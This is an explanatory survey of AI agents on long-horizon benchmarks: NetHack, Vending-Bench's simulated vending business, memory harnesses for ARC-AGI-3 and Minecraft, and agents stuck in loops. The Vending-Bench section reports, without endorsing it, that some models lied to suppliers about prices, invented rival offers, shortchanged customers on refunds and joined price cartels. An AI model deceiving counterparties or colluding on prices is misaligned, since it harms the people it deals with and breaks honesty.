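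The researchers separated the difficulties further with MiniHack, a set of short tasks built from NetHack's rules. GPT-5 with skills almost always succeeded at finding its way through rooms and corridors. Skills also raised its success rate from 28% to 97% on a task where it had to find a wand and use it to kill a minotaur. In the hardest task, which combines these demands, the player has to get through a maze before starving, find items for crossing a river of lava, and keep a wand for the minotaur at the end. GPT-5 never completed it with single commands and completed it 25% of the time with skills. With skills, GPT-5 did much better on the separate jobs than on the whole sequence, which suggests that planning is one of the remaining problems. Cupiał and colleagues also list resource management, fine tactical control and rare knowledge among the difficulties that their skills don't fix.

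An agent that has only skills can get stuck when none of them fits. In one game, GPT-5 had both skills and single commands. A guard in a vault demanded that it drop its gold, but it had no skill for this. GPT-5 opened and cancelled unrelated menus, tried to explore, and walked north and back south before it used single commands to drop all 650 gold pieces and leave.

These experiments probably understate what GPT-5 could do with a good memory, because the agents saw only their two most recent observations and five turns of history. A run also ended after 5,000 steps, or after 150 steps without progress, so a slow agent could score badly even if it didn't die.

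Practice can make up for a large gap in general ability, at least near the top of the dungeon. Cupiał and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a very small model, first on games played by a larger model and then by trial and error. With skills, it reached 5.25%, slightly more than GPT-5 reached without any training on the game.

### Why could a hand-written bot win?

A rule-based program called BotHack won NetHack in 2015 without human help, years before language models could play it. BotHack is an exception to the claim in ICLR Blogposts that no non-human agent has ever won, though the claim may be true of agents in the version of the game that researchers use. In that version, a hand-coded program was still the strongest agent when Paglieri and colleagues introduced BALROG.

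Such a program has big advantages over a language model. It reads the map as exact data and can check health, hunger and nearby monsters every turn without forgetting. Its programmer has also decided in advance what it should do in thousands of situations. A language model may know the same rules, but it has to think of the right one at the right moment. BotHack's win therefore suggests that a player can get through NetHack by applying known rules consistently, without much new insight. One win doesn't show that this is easy, since the bot may have lost many other games.

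Some harnesses now do part of this checking. The skills in Cupiał and colleagues' harness stop when the player loses health or a new monster appears, so the model can reconsider its next action.

### Results from late 2026

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. GPT-6 Astra now has the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, scoring 20.61% in one of its five games. The leaderboard's standard agent still has no tools and sees only the last 16 observations. Astra scored well above GPT-5.2's best result with far less help and fewer attempts, which suggests that much of the improvement is due to the model.

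Fox and colleagues' own agent uses a general-purpose coding harness that writes every observation, action and result to a log, which the agent can search with code. The harness also stops a planned sequence of moves if the player takes damage. GPT-5.6 reached 25.66% in the best of ten first attempts.

The prompt supplied some of the strategy. It set the goal of maximising the chance of eventually winning, and told the agent to eat before hunger became serious, avoid resting near enemies, never take the up staircase on the first level, and descend when prepared. These rules address several mistakes earlier agents had made, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would have avoided them unaided.

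The researchers also let each agent play five games in a row from the same seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon. The agent kept its log after each death. GPT-5.6's best score within a series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. Luck alone raises an agent's best score over five games, but this applied equally to the agents without a log, so the log itself must have helped. The log made only a modest difference in the first game of a series.

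| Model | Setup | Games | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Standard BALROG agent, 2024 | 5 | 1.57% on average |
| GPT-5 | Single commands | 32 | 1.78% on average |
| GPT-5 | 78 ready-made skills | 32 | 4.64% on average |
| GPT-5.2 | Python interface, automatic exploration, notes | 37 | 12.56% at best |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG leaderboard | 5 | 20.61% at best |
| GPT-5.6 | Coding tools and a full log, first attempt | 10 | 25.66% at best |
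| GPT-5.6 | The same, with five attempts from one seed | 10 series | 40.8% at best |

The averages and the best results in the table are not comparable, since the best of many games can be far above a typical one. The 40.8% also comes from an easier test than the others. An agent that starts again from the same seed can use what it learned about that dungeon, such as where the stairs are or what killed it last time. This removes much of what makes NetHack unusual. Even so, neither GPT-5.6 nor Kimi K3 won a game in any of its series.

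## Can a model run a simulated shop for a year?

Current models can run a simulated vending machine for a full year and make money. In a simulation built by the company Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average, the best score the company had published by late September 2026. When Andon Labs introduced the first version in February 2025, every model it tested lost money in at least one run.

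Running the machine is more forgiving than playing NetHack. Most mistakes cost a few dollars, and an agent that did nothing could pay the machine's daily fee for 250 days before running out of money.

### How the first Vending-Bench works

In Backlund and Petersson's version, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. It uses a search engine to look for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. If an address belongs to a real company, the simulation looks up information about it, and GPT-4o writes a reply that arrives the next day. To place an order, the agent has to name the products and quantities and give a delivery address and an account number. The goods reach its storage a few days later.

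A language model can't do physical work, so the agent tells a sub-agent to stock the machine, collect the cash and set the prices. Each use of a tool moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold and whether it has new email. In most of the experiments, the harness gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent could store unlimited information in a scratchpad and two databases.

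The simulation works out sales once a day. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a base number of sales B, a reference price r and a price elasticity ε, which is a negative number that sets how strongly customers react to the price. If the agent charges p, the calculation that Backlund and Petersson describe is roughly

expected sales = B × [1 + ε(p − r)/r] × day × month × weather × variety

With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 10% above the reference price reduces sales by 15%. Customers buy more on a sunny weekend in June than on a rainy Monday in February. A good range of products raises sales, but too many options can reduce them by up to half. The simulation adds random noise and caps sales at the stock in the machine.

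The final score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the agent goes bankrupt first, so an agent that uses more messages per day gets through fewer days.

### Large differences between runs of one model

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a chat interface, using the same tools as the models.

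| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average describes its individual runs poorly. The model made a profit in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. Since the two unprofitable runs each ended between $476 and $500, the three profitable ones must have averaged almost $3,400. The standard deviation across the five runs was therefore at least about $1,580, or 70% of the average. o3-mini, a smaller model, made a profit in four of five runs, but earned much less. Five runs are too few to say which model was more reliable.

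The human also made more money than most of the models averaged, and thought bankruptcy very unlikely however many times they played. This is only one player's opinion, but it seems believable because many of the models' failures began when an agent tried to stock goods that had not arrived yet, a problem a person would solve by waiting a few hours.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the business very well in its best run, tracking daily sales of each product and working out that more people bought drinks at weekends, which the human never noticed. But it also ordered new stock when it already had plenty in storage. That run had the highest net worth because unsold stock counted towards the score. Only one of the ten Sonnet and o3-mini runs ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was a different run.

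The models' use of tools also fell sharply after about 120 simulated days. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopping about 82% of the way through.

### What does an empty machine cost?

The arithmetic of the business is simple. On any day,

profit = units sold × (price − wholesale cost) − $2

The human sold 344 items in 67 days and increased their net worth by $344. Adding back the $2 daily fee for 67 days gives $478, so they made about $1.39 on each item before the fee. At about five items a day, they made a little over $7 a day before the fee and just over $5 after it.

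If the machine had stood empty for a week, the human would have lost $14 in fees instead of gaining about $36. The week would have cost them $50, mostly in missed sales. Two sales a day would cover the fee.

An empty machine costs a successful agent much more. GPT-6 Astra's score in the newer version works out to about $43 a day before the fee, so a week without stock would cost it around $300. A business can therefore do badly without any dramatic failure. An agent that forgets to reorder for a week every month loses about a quarter of its possible sales, even if it makes every other decision well.

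Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of financial pressure on GPT-4o mini by changing its starting balance and fee. When it started with only $100, the agent sold far fewer items because it had less time to place a first order before the money ran out. A $5 fee ended every run within 100 days. Surprisingly, removing the fee did not increase sales. The agent tended to keep waiting for the next day, as if there were no longer a reason to act.

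### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The model plays Charles Paxton, an AI agent running an outdoor machine in San Francisco. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard shows the average of five runs.

Andon Labs had been running real vending machines in the meantime and used that experience to make the simulation messier. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices, or offer one thing and deliver another, and even honest ones bargain for a good price. Deliveries can be late, and a supplier the agent has relied on for months can go out of business. Customers sometimes write to demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version.

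The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. An agent can't do well by filling its storage, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. It has to stop buying early enough to sell its stock, and it has to collect the cash from the machine, because only card payments reach the account automatically. All this is in the system prompt, so an agent that ends the year with a full storeroom has either lost track of what it was told to maximise or planned badly.

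We can't compare scores from the two versions directly, because the newer one lasts longer, has harder suppliers and doesn't count stock.

### From $5,000 to $15,000

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard. The last column of the table compares each score with that figure.

| Model | Reported | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
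|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Max effort | May 2026 | $2,992 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, High effort | May 2026 | $5,787 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By August 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | 23% |
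| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 | 9% |

The newest scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used six runs per model. GPT-6 Sol is impressive for its price. Running it for a simulated year cost $104 in fees paid to its developer, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $476 for Opus 5.5. Grok improved even faster than OpenAI's models, since Grok 4.3 had finished with an average of $35, far less than it started with.

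The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not the result of a person playing for a simulated year. It depends on assumptions about how cheaply a player can buy and how much the machine can sell, so percentages based on it are approximate. But it does suggest that even the best models earn much less than they could.

Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives a spread of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. Those figures could be standard deviations or standard errors, but in either case we can't tell which model is better. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is much more likely to be real. Astra's spread is ±$1,074, or 7% of its average, so its runs varied far less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in the first version.

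Andon Labs fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out, and the line rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the best score would take almost five years to rise from GPT-6 Astra's to $63,000. But the best score nearly tripled in the roughly ten months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. If it kept nearly tripling every ten months, it would reach $63,000 in a little over a year. The straight line fits well so far, but I wouldn't put much weight on either projection.

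### Why did Opus 4.8 earn less than Opus 4.7?

A trend through record-setting models leaves out every model that did worse than its predecessor. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026 as an improvement on Opus 4.7. It did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of the company's other tests but made about $7,900 less on Vending-Bench 2.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes mistakes that the company normally sees in much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It had started with $500, so it must have earned most of that money by running the business reasonably well. A $9,000 loss in one run lowers a five-run average by $1,800.

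Opus 4.8 also accepted wholesale prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left the machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy note about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it repeated the test with a lower effort setting, which makes the model reason less before it acts. Opus 4.8's balance was $2,992 at Max effort and $5,787 at High. At Max, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, and the harness compacted its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs therefore suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window and made the agent forget more.

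This is plausible because the benchmark manages the agent's history itself instead of using Claude's own system. A third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, puts the limit at about 69,000 tokens, far below what current models can take in. It also says the agent is charged $100 for every million tokens it writes. If this is right, long reasoning directly reduces the agent's balance, even if the agent forgets nothing.

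But the effort setting can explain only part of the drop. Lowering it recovered about $2,800 of the $7,900 drop, or 35%. Opus 4.8 at High effort wrote about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did at Max, but earned only about half as much. More reasoning isn't always harmful either, since Opus 4.7 earned more at Max effort ($10,937) than at High ($7,971).

The rest probably has more to do with training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the company trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on dealing with adversarial agents. It then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better but was easier to cheat and worse at getting good deals.

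Anthropic's explanation fits the payments to scammers and the high wholesale prices very well. It fits the empty machine and the duplicate notes less well, because those look like failures to keep track of the business. More frequent compaction could have caused them at Max effort. Both explanations may be right. We can't separate them properly without a version of Opus 4.8 with the old training, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

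Opus 4.8 had not become generally worse at business tasks. On AutomationBench, in which an agent completes office workflows across dozens of connected applications, it scored 15.5%, up from 9.9% for Opus 4.7. Those tasks contain planted distractions, but the agent doesn't have to bargain with anyone trying to take its money.

Other drops are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but Opus 5's runs varied so much that chance may explain a good part of the gap. Opus 5.5's refusal to join price cartels, which Opus 5 had joined, can't explain it, because the agent has no competitors in these runs. I don't know why Fable 5.1 earned only $5,422. The earlier Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, so it would be strange if its successor couldn't keep to a long task.

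### Bargaining, pricing and deception

Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and buy at good prices. Steady tool use is a sign of long-horizon coherence, and it is a change from early 2025, when models did less and less as a run went on. Good prices depend much more on bargaining and finding the right supplier.

Bargaining can greatly affect the score. Suppose an agent buys cans for $1.25 each and sells six a day at the reference price of $2.50, making $7.50 a day. If it persuades the supplier to halve its price, it makes $11.25 a day, or 50% more, from the same sales. Andon Labs found roughly this difference in bargaining between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. An agent that bargains better could therefore finish far ahead of one that is equally good at remembering orders and keeping the machine full.

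Models have differed widely in how much they pay for stock. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. It also paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Andon Labs attributed this to too much trust. An agent this trusting may remember its goal and still fail to protect itself from bad deals.

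Setting prices well requires some skill too, but small errors are cheap. If c is the wholesale cost, the most profitable price under the formula for expected sales is

p* = ½ [c + r(1 + 1/|ε|)]

For the can that costs $1.25, this gives $2.71. Charging $2.71 instead of $2.50 raises daily profit by only 2%, from $7.50 to $7.66. Larger errors matter more. At $3.50, the agent would sell fewer than three cans a day and make $5.40. An approximate price is therefore good enough, but the agent has to notice when customers stop buying and lower a price that is far too high. In a version of the test where several agents compete at the same location, Opus 4.8 kept its Coke price well above its rivals' after sales had stopped, and justified this as ["premium positioning"](#).

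Finally, an agent can earn more by lying. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5 also made up rival offers and paid customers almost nothing in refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The score counts only money, so an agent gets no credit for refusing to do such things. But deception isn't necessary for a high score, because GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

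## Is lack of memory the cause of the breakdowns?

Lack of memory explains some breakdowns, but many agents fail while the facts they need are still in their context. The first Vending-Bench paper checked whether agents get into trouble late in long runs because their early history no longer fits in the context window, and found little sign of this. Better memory systems have since helped agents get much further in puzzle games and Minecraft, although none of the agents in those experiments killed the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss.

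### Did the shopkeepers fail when their history filled up?

Backlund and Petersson compared the simulated day when an agent's history reached the 30,000-token limit with the day when the agent stopped selling. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history was full after 51 days, and its sales stopped after 102. For o3-mini, the figures were 52 and 86. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days, more than three weeks before its history was full.

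Across nine models, the correlation between the day a model stopped selling and the day its history filled was only 0.167, which Backlund and Petersson count as evidence against memory limits as the cause. But this figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days and didn't fill its history until day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, so it probably had only one run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this higher correlation doesn't show that a full history causes breakdowns, because an agent that writes little each day will tend to reach both dates later.

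Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their history had reached its limit and stopped growing, and Sonnet kept selling for about seven weeks past that point. This is evidence against the idea that long inputs alone confused the models, since they should then have got worse while the history was still growing. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because an agent begins to lose old history only once the limit is reached.

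Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. Agents with more history did worse, the opposite of what we'd expect if they were failing because their history didn't fit. There were only five runs per setting and the results varied a lot, so I wouldn't conclude that extra history is harmful. Agents with a short history did not use their notes noticeably more to make up for it.

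The records of individual runs are the best evidence. When an agent placed an order, the supplier emailed an expected delivery date. Agents typically assumed that the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although delivery could come later in the day. The agents then told the sub-agent to stock the machine, received an error, and tried to solve a problem that did not exist. Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money.

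The email was only a few days old, so it was very probably still in the history. In its shortest run, Sonnet also mistook the bankruptcy condition for ten days without sales, when it was actually ten days without paying the fee. More memory would not have corrected either mistake. The agents needed to check the storage again or reread the rule.

### Four ways to lose a fact

"Lack of memory" can refer to at least four different failures, and a larger context window does little about most of them.

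Sometimes an agent never records a fact it later needs. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, mostly transcribed what Pokémon characters had said. Even a careful agent can miss something, because it doesn't know in advance what will matter. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle game in which the board reset and the agent needed a map of what it had seen over the previous 22 turns. It could reconstruct the map only because the harness had kept the pictures.

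An agent can also record something false. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent that mistook a pale wolf on a hillside for a sheep and planned to go back for food. Claude made similar errors about the barriers in the Cinnabar Mansion. A false note can also trap an agent in a loop.

A correct record is no use as memory if the agent never reads it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its Vending-Bench scratchpad, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never read any of them. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped it reason. The human player used the same scratchpad to store information needed later, such as suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

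Finally, an agent can lose a good record when its context is compacted or when it tidies its notes. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, deleted its note on what Victory Road's floor switches looked like, and frequent compaction may also have hurt Opus 4.8's vending business. Lack of memory explains this kind of failure better than it explains the others.

### How Claude's notes changed

Anthropic compared the notes of two Claude models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town. In one file, it used several lines to record that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars and that only Weedle is poisonous. Opus 4.6 had 10 files, organised into folders, and had earned three badges.

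Opus 4.6's file of lessons included advice to knock out a Bellsprout before it could put Claude's Pokémon to sleep, and a reminder that the bag holds only 20 items. Another lesson was that entering a maze of spinning tiles at a different height leads to a different place, so Claude should try every entrance. These notes are much more useful because the agent can act on them next time. We can't attribute the badges to them, though, since Opus 4.6 was also better at seeing and planning.

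One entry recorded that a wall was "CONFIRMED SOLID" along 20 tiles and gave the step at which Claude had established this. The entry saved Claude from bumping into the wall again if it was right, but if it was wrong, it could have led Claude to dismiss the only way forward, as Opus 4.5's belief that items were worthless did in Silph Co.

The models also got better at compaction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever compaction budget Anthropic gave it. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes this to better choices about what to remember. The newer models are probably better at searching too, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that a larger budget does little for a model that can't summarise its own work well.

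A memory limit can change an agent's behaviour before the agent has lost any information. According to an Anthropic post on harnesses for long tasks, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the end of its context window, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not solve the problem, so the engineers had to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handover. The resets became unnecessary with Opus 4.5 because it no longer behaved this way.

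When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that notes stored in files improved its play in Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. The announcement gives only these ratios, so the gain may have been large or small. The result fits the pattern in Pokémon, where the value of a notes file depended greatly on which model kept it.

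Hu's Pokémon harness shows what such a model can do with very simple tools. Fable 5 could change its notes only by overwriting all of them, so it had to decide at each update what to keep. It organised them under headings it chose itself, such as team, items and milestones. Its early note on how to get past ledges survived dozens of compactions. But an agent that rewrites all its notes can drop an important line at any update.

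### Keeping a complete record

The harness can save everything instead of relying on the agent to choose what to save. Fox and colleagues did this with the text log that helped GPT-5.6 learn from its earlier deaths in NetHack. They also tested the log on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it, although both versions could write files and run code.

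The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In one of these, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. The agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well in games where the board shows nearly everything that matters. We would expect this pattern if lack of memory was the obstacle in the harder games.

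A complete record is not enough by itself, because the agent has to find the relevant lines in logs that sometimes grew to 320,000 lines. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it had the log but could only read files, about the same as the agent that had no log but a full set of tools. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Letting the agent write files added only another 2.9 points.

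Fox and colleagues then deleted all the agents' own files after every model call. The agent with the log lost half a point, while the one without it lost about four. So the agents' notes mattered mainly as a substitute for the log.

The size of the context window also mattered much less once the log existed. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3% when the harness compacted its history at 64,000 tokens, slightly more than when it did so at 244,000. Without the log, its score fell as the limit shrank. The researchers ran each smaller limit only once, but Kimi K3 showed the same pattern.

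Because text can leave out what something looked like, the harness built by Han and colleagues saves every image the game returns, including the frames of short animations. The agent can reopen any of them, compare several, or enlarge part of one. Han and colleagues added the parts of the harness one at a time and had GPT-5.6 Sol play the same 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. With a continuous conversation and compaction, the model scored 65.82. Adding two notes files and instructions to build up a model of the game raised the score to 70.05. The stored images and the inspection tool raised it to 94.10, and a tool for reading exact pixel colours raised it to 99.00.

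Not all of the 24-point gain is due to memory, because the inspection tool also lets the agent look more closely at the current screen. On a separate test with mazes and tangled lines, where each question has a single picture and no history, the same harness raised accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2%. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the models came out after the public games and may have been trained on them. Still, cutting the context window from 200,000 to 100,000 tokens lowered the ARC-AGI-3 score by only 0.4 points, which is consistent with Fox and colleagues' findings.

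### A filesystem for what an agent has seen and learned

An archive of images has the same weakness as a long log. An agent that can open a picture only by its turn number has to know roughly when it saw something. The system that Su and colleagues published in October 2026, called MFM, adds a searchable index and links the agent's notes to the evidence behind them. They write the memory at step t as

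Mₜ = (Eₜ, Iₜ, Cₜ)

E is the set of past episodes, each of which contains images, game data, actions and results from one stretch of play. I is the index, and C is everything the agent has written. Each entry in the index has the form

zᵢ = (idᵢ, kᵢ, ρᵢ)

where id identifies the episode, k is a set of search terms and ρ points to the stored files. The search terms include the time, the position, the type of action and a one-line result. For example, if the agent spends 260 steps trying to walk somewhere and moves 0.2 blocks, the harness tags the episode "stuck". The harness derives these entries from the game's data, so a model that misunderstands what happened can't write the misunderstanding into the index.

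To remember something, the agent searches the index and opens the images it needs. It found out about the wolf by enlarging the stored picture, then corrected its note and looked for food elsewhere. If it had stored only the word "sheep", it would have had to walk back and look.

The agent's own part of the memory contains local discoveries, general lessons, the current plan and small programs for actions it expects to repeat. The harness shows the agent the plan on every turn. The agent occasionally revises these files based on new evidence, but it cannot alter the episodes, so a careless revision doesn't destroy the original record.

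In one run, an agent cut a staircase by hand, turned the procedure into a program and used that program 60 times. It also traced its death in lava to another program, inherited from an earlier life, that had released the sneak key, which keeps a player from walking off an edge. The agent then disabled that program.

### How far did the memory take GPT-6 Astra?

Su and colleagues tested MFM on two Minecraft tasks. Mining a diamond from scratch has 10 milestones and a limit of 12,000 steps, and killing the dragon has 24 milestones and a limit of 36,000 steps. Each step is one game tick, or 1/20 of a second, and the agent usually plans many steps at once. The agent sees the screen and receives data such as its position and inventory. It has ready-made actions for small jobs such as walking to a coordinate, but none for larger jobs such as building a portal.

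The researchers compared MFM with their own versions of Fox and colleagues' text log and Han and colleagues' image archive, and with an agent that had no lasting memory. The table gives the average number of milestones reached over three seeds, each of which determined the Minecraft world.

| Memory | Diamond, GPT-6 Astra (of 10) | Dragon, GPT-5.6 Sol (of 24) | Dragon, Claude Opus 5 (of 24) | Dragon, GPT-6 Astra (of 24) |
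|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that lasts | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Text log | 9.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Image archive | 9.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| MFM | 10.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 16.0 |

The three models were almost equal on the dragon task without lasting memory, but with MFM, Astra was more than five milestones ahead of the others. Poor memory had apparently obscured a large difference in ability, so someone testing the models with a minimal harness could easily have concluded that Astra was no better at Minecraft than Opus 5.

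All three Astra runs with MFM reached 16 milestones, while the image archive's average and spread imply that its runs reached 12, 13 and 13. If the two systems were equally good, the chance of all three MFM runs beating all three image-archive runs would be 1 in 20. The other two models also did best with MFM, which makes luck less likely, though MFM's lead over the image archive was under two milestones for each.

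The comparison with the agent that had no lasting memory probably overstates what long-term memory contributes, because that agent also lacked a short list of recent events and a map of where it had been, which the other three received on every turn. Its poor memory also made it more expensive. In one dragon run each with Opus 5, it cost $969 and MFM cost $108.

Su and colleagues also removed parts of MFM. On the dragon task, Astra's score fell from 16.0 milestones to 9.7 without the stored images, to 9.3 with a plain chronological log in place of the index, and to 9.0 without the periodic revision of its notes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 10.7 to 9.0 without the programs that agents write for themselves.

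Astra did worse with each of the three reduced versions than with the text log, where it reached 11.0 without stored images or MFM's index. The three losses also add up to 20 milestones, more than the full system achieved. The parts may depend on one another, or the agent may have kept relying on a part that had been removed. In either case, the loss from removing a part doesn't measure how much that part contributes to the full system.

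Su and colleagues also checked whether opening a stored image affected what the agent did next. On the diamond task, the agent chose a new destination in 17% of turns when it opened a stored image, compared with 7% when it didn't. In 42 of 48 cases (88%), the new destination was close to where the agent had recorded the image, compared with 37% expected by chance.

They conclude that retrieval determines where the agent goes next. But the agent had instructions to look at a stored image before walking to a remembered place, so in some of these cases it had presumably chosen the place before it retrieved the image.

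### Agents that inherited a map

The second experiment measures the value of the memory's contents more directly. Su and colleagues took the memory of an agent that had explored a world and gave different amounts of it to new agents in the same world. Some received none, some received the record up to step 3,000 or 6,000, and some received the full record. Each agent then had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold.

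Agents succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts when they inherited the full record, and in 1 of 12 when they inherited no memory. If the record made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 experiments. Agents did no better than those with no memory if their inherited record ended before the explorer found the ore they needed. These agents had the same index and tools as agents with the full record, so the benefit came from knowing where the ore was, and the successful agents dug straight to it.

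The result is strong, but it tests a fairly easy use of memory. The agent needs to find one location and go there, and the location is still correct because ore doesn't move. A record of the Cinnabar Mansion would be harder to use because the mansion's barriers change.

Inherited programs helped less than a remembered location, which made the difference between success and failure. With the programs from an earlier life, agents needed 30% fewer steps to make an iron shield, 26% fewer to cook meat and 7% fewer to climb out of a sealed hole. But they also completed all three tasks without the programs.

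### Why was the dragon still alive?

Astra reached its sixteenth milestone by picking up netherrack, the common rock of the Nether. By then it had made diamond tools, built a portal and gone through it. Eight milestones remained, starting with killing a blaze and an enderman and ending with the dragon.

The time limit was one reason Astra didn't reach the dragon. The limit of 36,000 steps is half an hour of game time at 20 steps per second, and in one dragon run Astra started mining obsidian only at step 20,736. It got further in 141 hours on Vals AI's stream but still didn't reach the dragon, so a longer run would probably have earned more milestones but might not have ended in a win.

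The remaining milestones also require different abilities. To find a Nether fortress, the agent has to explore ground it has never seen, so its memory contains nothing about it. Su and colleagues name exploration as the main unsolved problem. To kill a blaze, the agent has to recognise a flying monster among flames and aim at it while under attack. No agent in their experiments did this without first writing a program to detect blazes in the image. An agent can keep such a program in memory for the next fight, but it must first be able to write it.

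The four Gemini agents that did kill the dragon had a much simpler memory, mostly shared text notes and reusable functions, but they had far more time and could act through Mineflayer. Better memory would probably not have shortened their long delay over the healing crystals, because the model very probably knew about the crystals all along.

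## Why do agents repeat actions that fail, and how do they get out?

Agents often repeat a failing action because they hold a false belief about the game that later observations don't correct. A history full of earlier mistakes can make this worse. Researchers have cut looping sharply by training a small model to avoid it, and shortening the history a model sees also helps on some tasks. There is much less evidence for the usual fixes in Pokémon harnesses, such as critics and cautious prompts.

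### A model of getting stuck

Suppose an agent that is making progress gets stuck with probability e at each step, and a stuck agent recovers with probability r at each step. Over a long run, it gets stuck about as often as it recovers. If π is the share of steps on which it makes progress, then

π × e = (1 − π) × r

which gives

π = r / (r + e)

Recovering quickly can matter more than making few errors. An agent with e = 0.01 gets stuck about once in every 100 steps of progress. If r = 0.1, it stays stuck for 10 steps on average and makes progress 91% of the time. If r = 0.001, it stays stuck for 1,000 steps on average and makes progress only 9% of the time. Cutting its errors to a tenth without improving its recovery would raise that 9% to only 50%.

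A constant r is too simple, though. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines agents working on computer desktops and websites. In the desktop tasks, the median recovery took two steps, but the longest took 78. If r were constant, a median of two steps would make a 78-step recovery almost impossible, so some errors must be much harder to escape than others.

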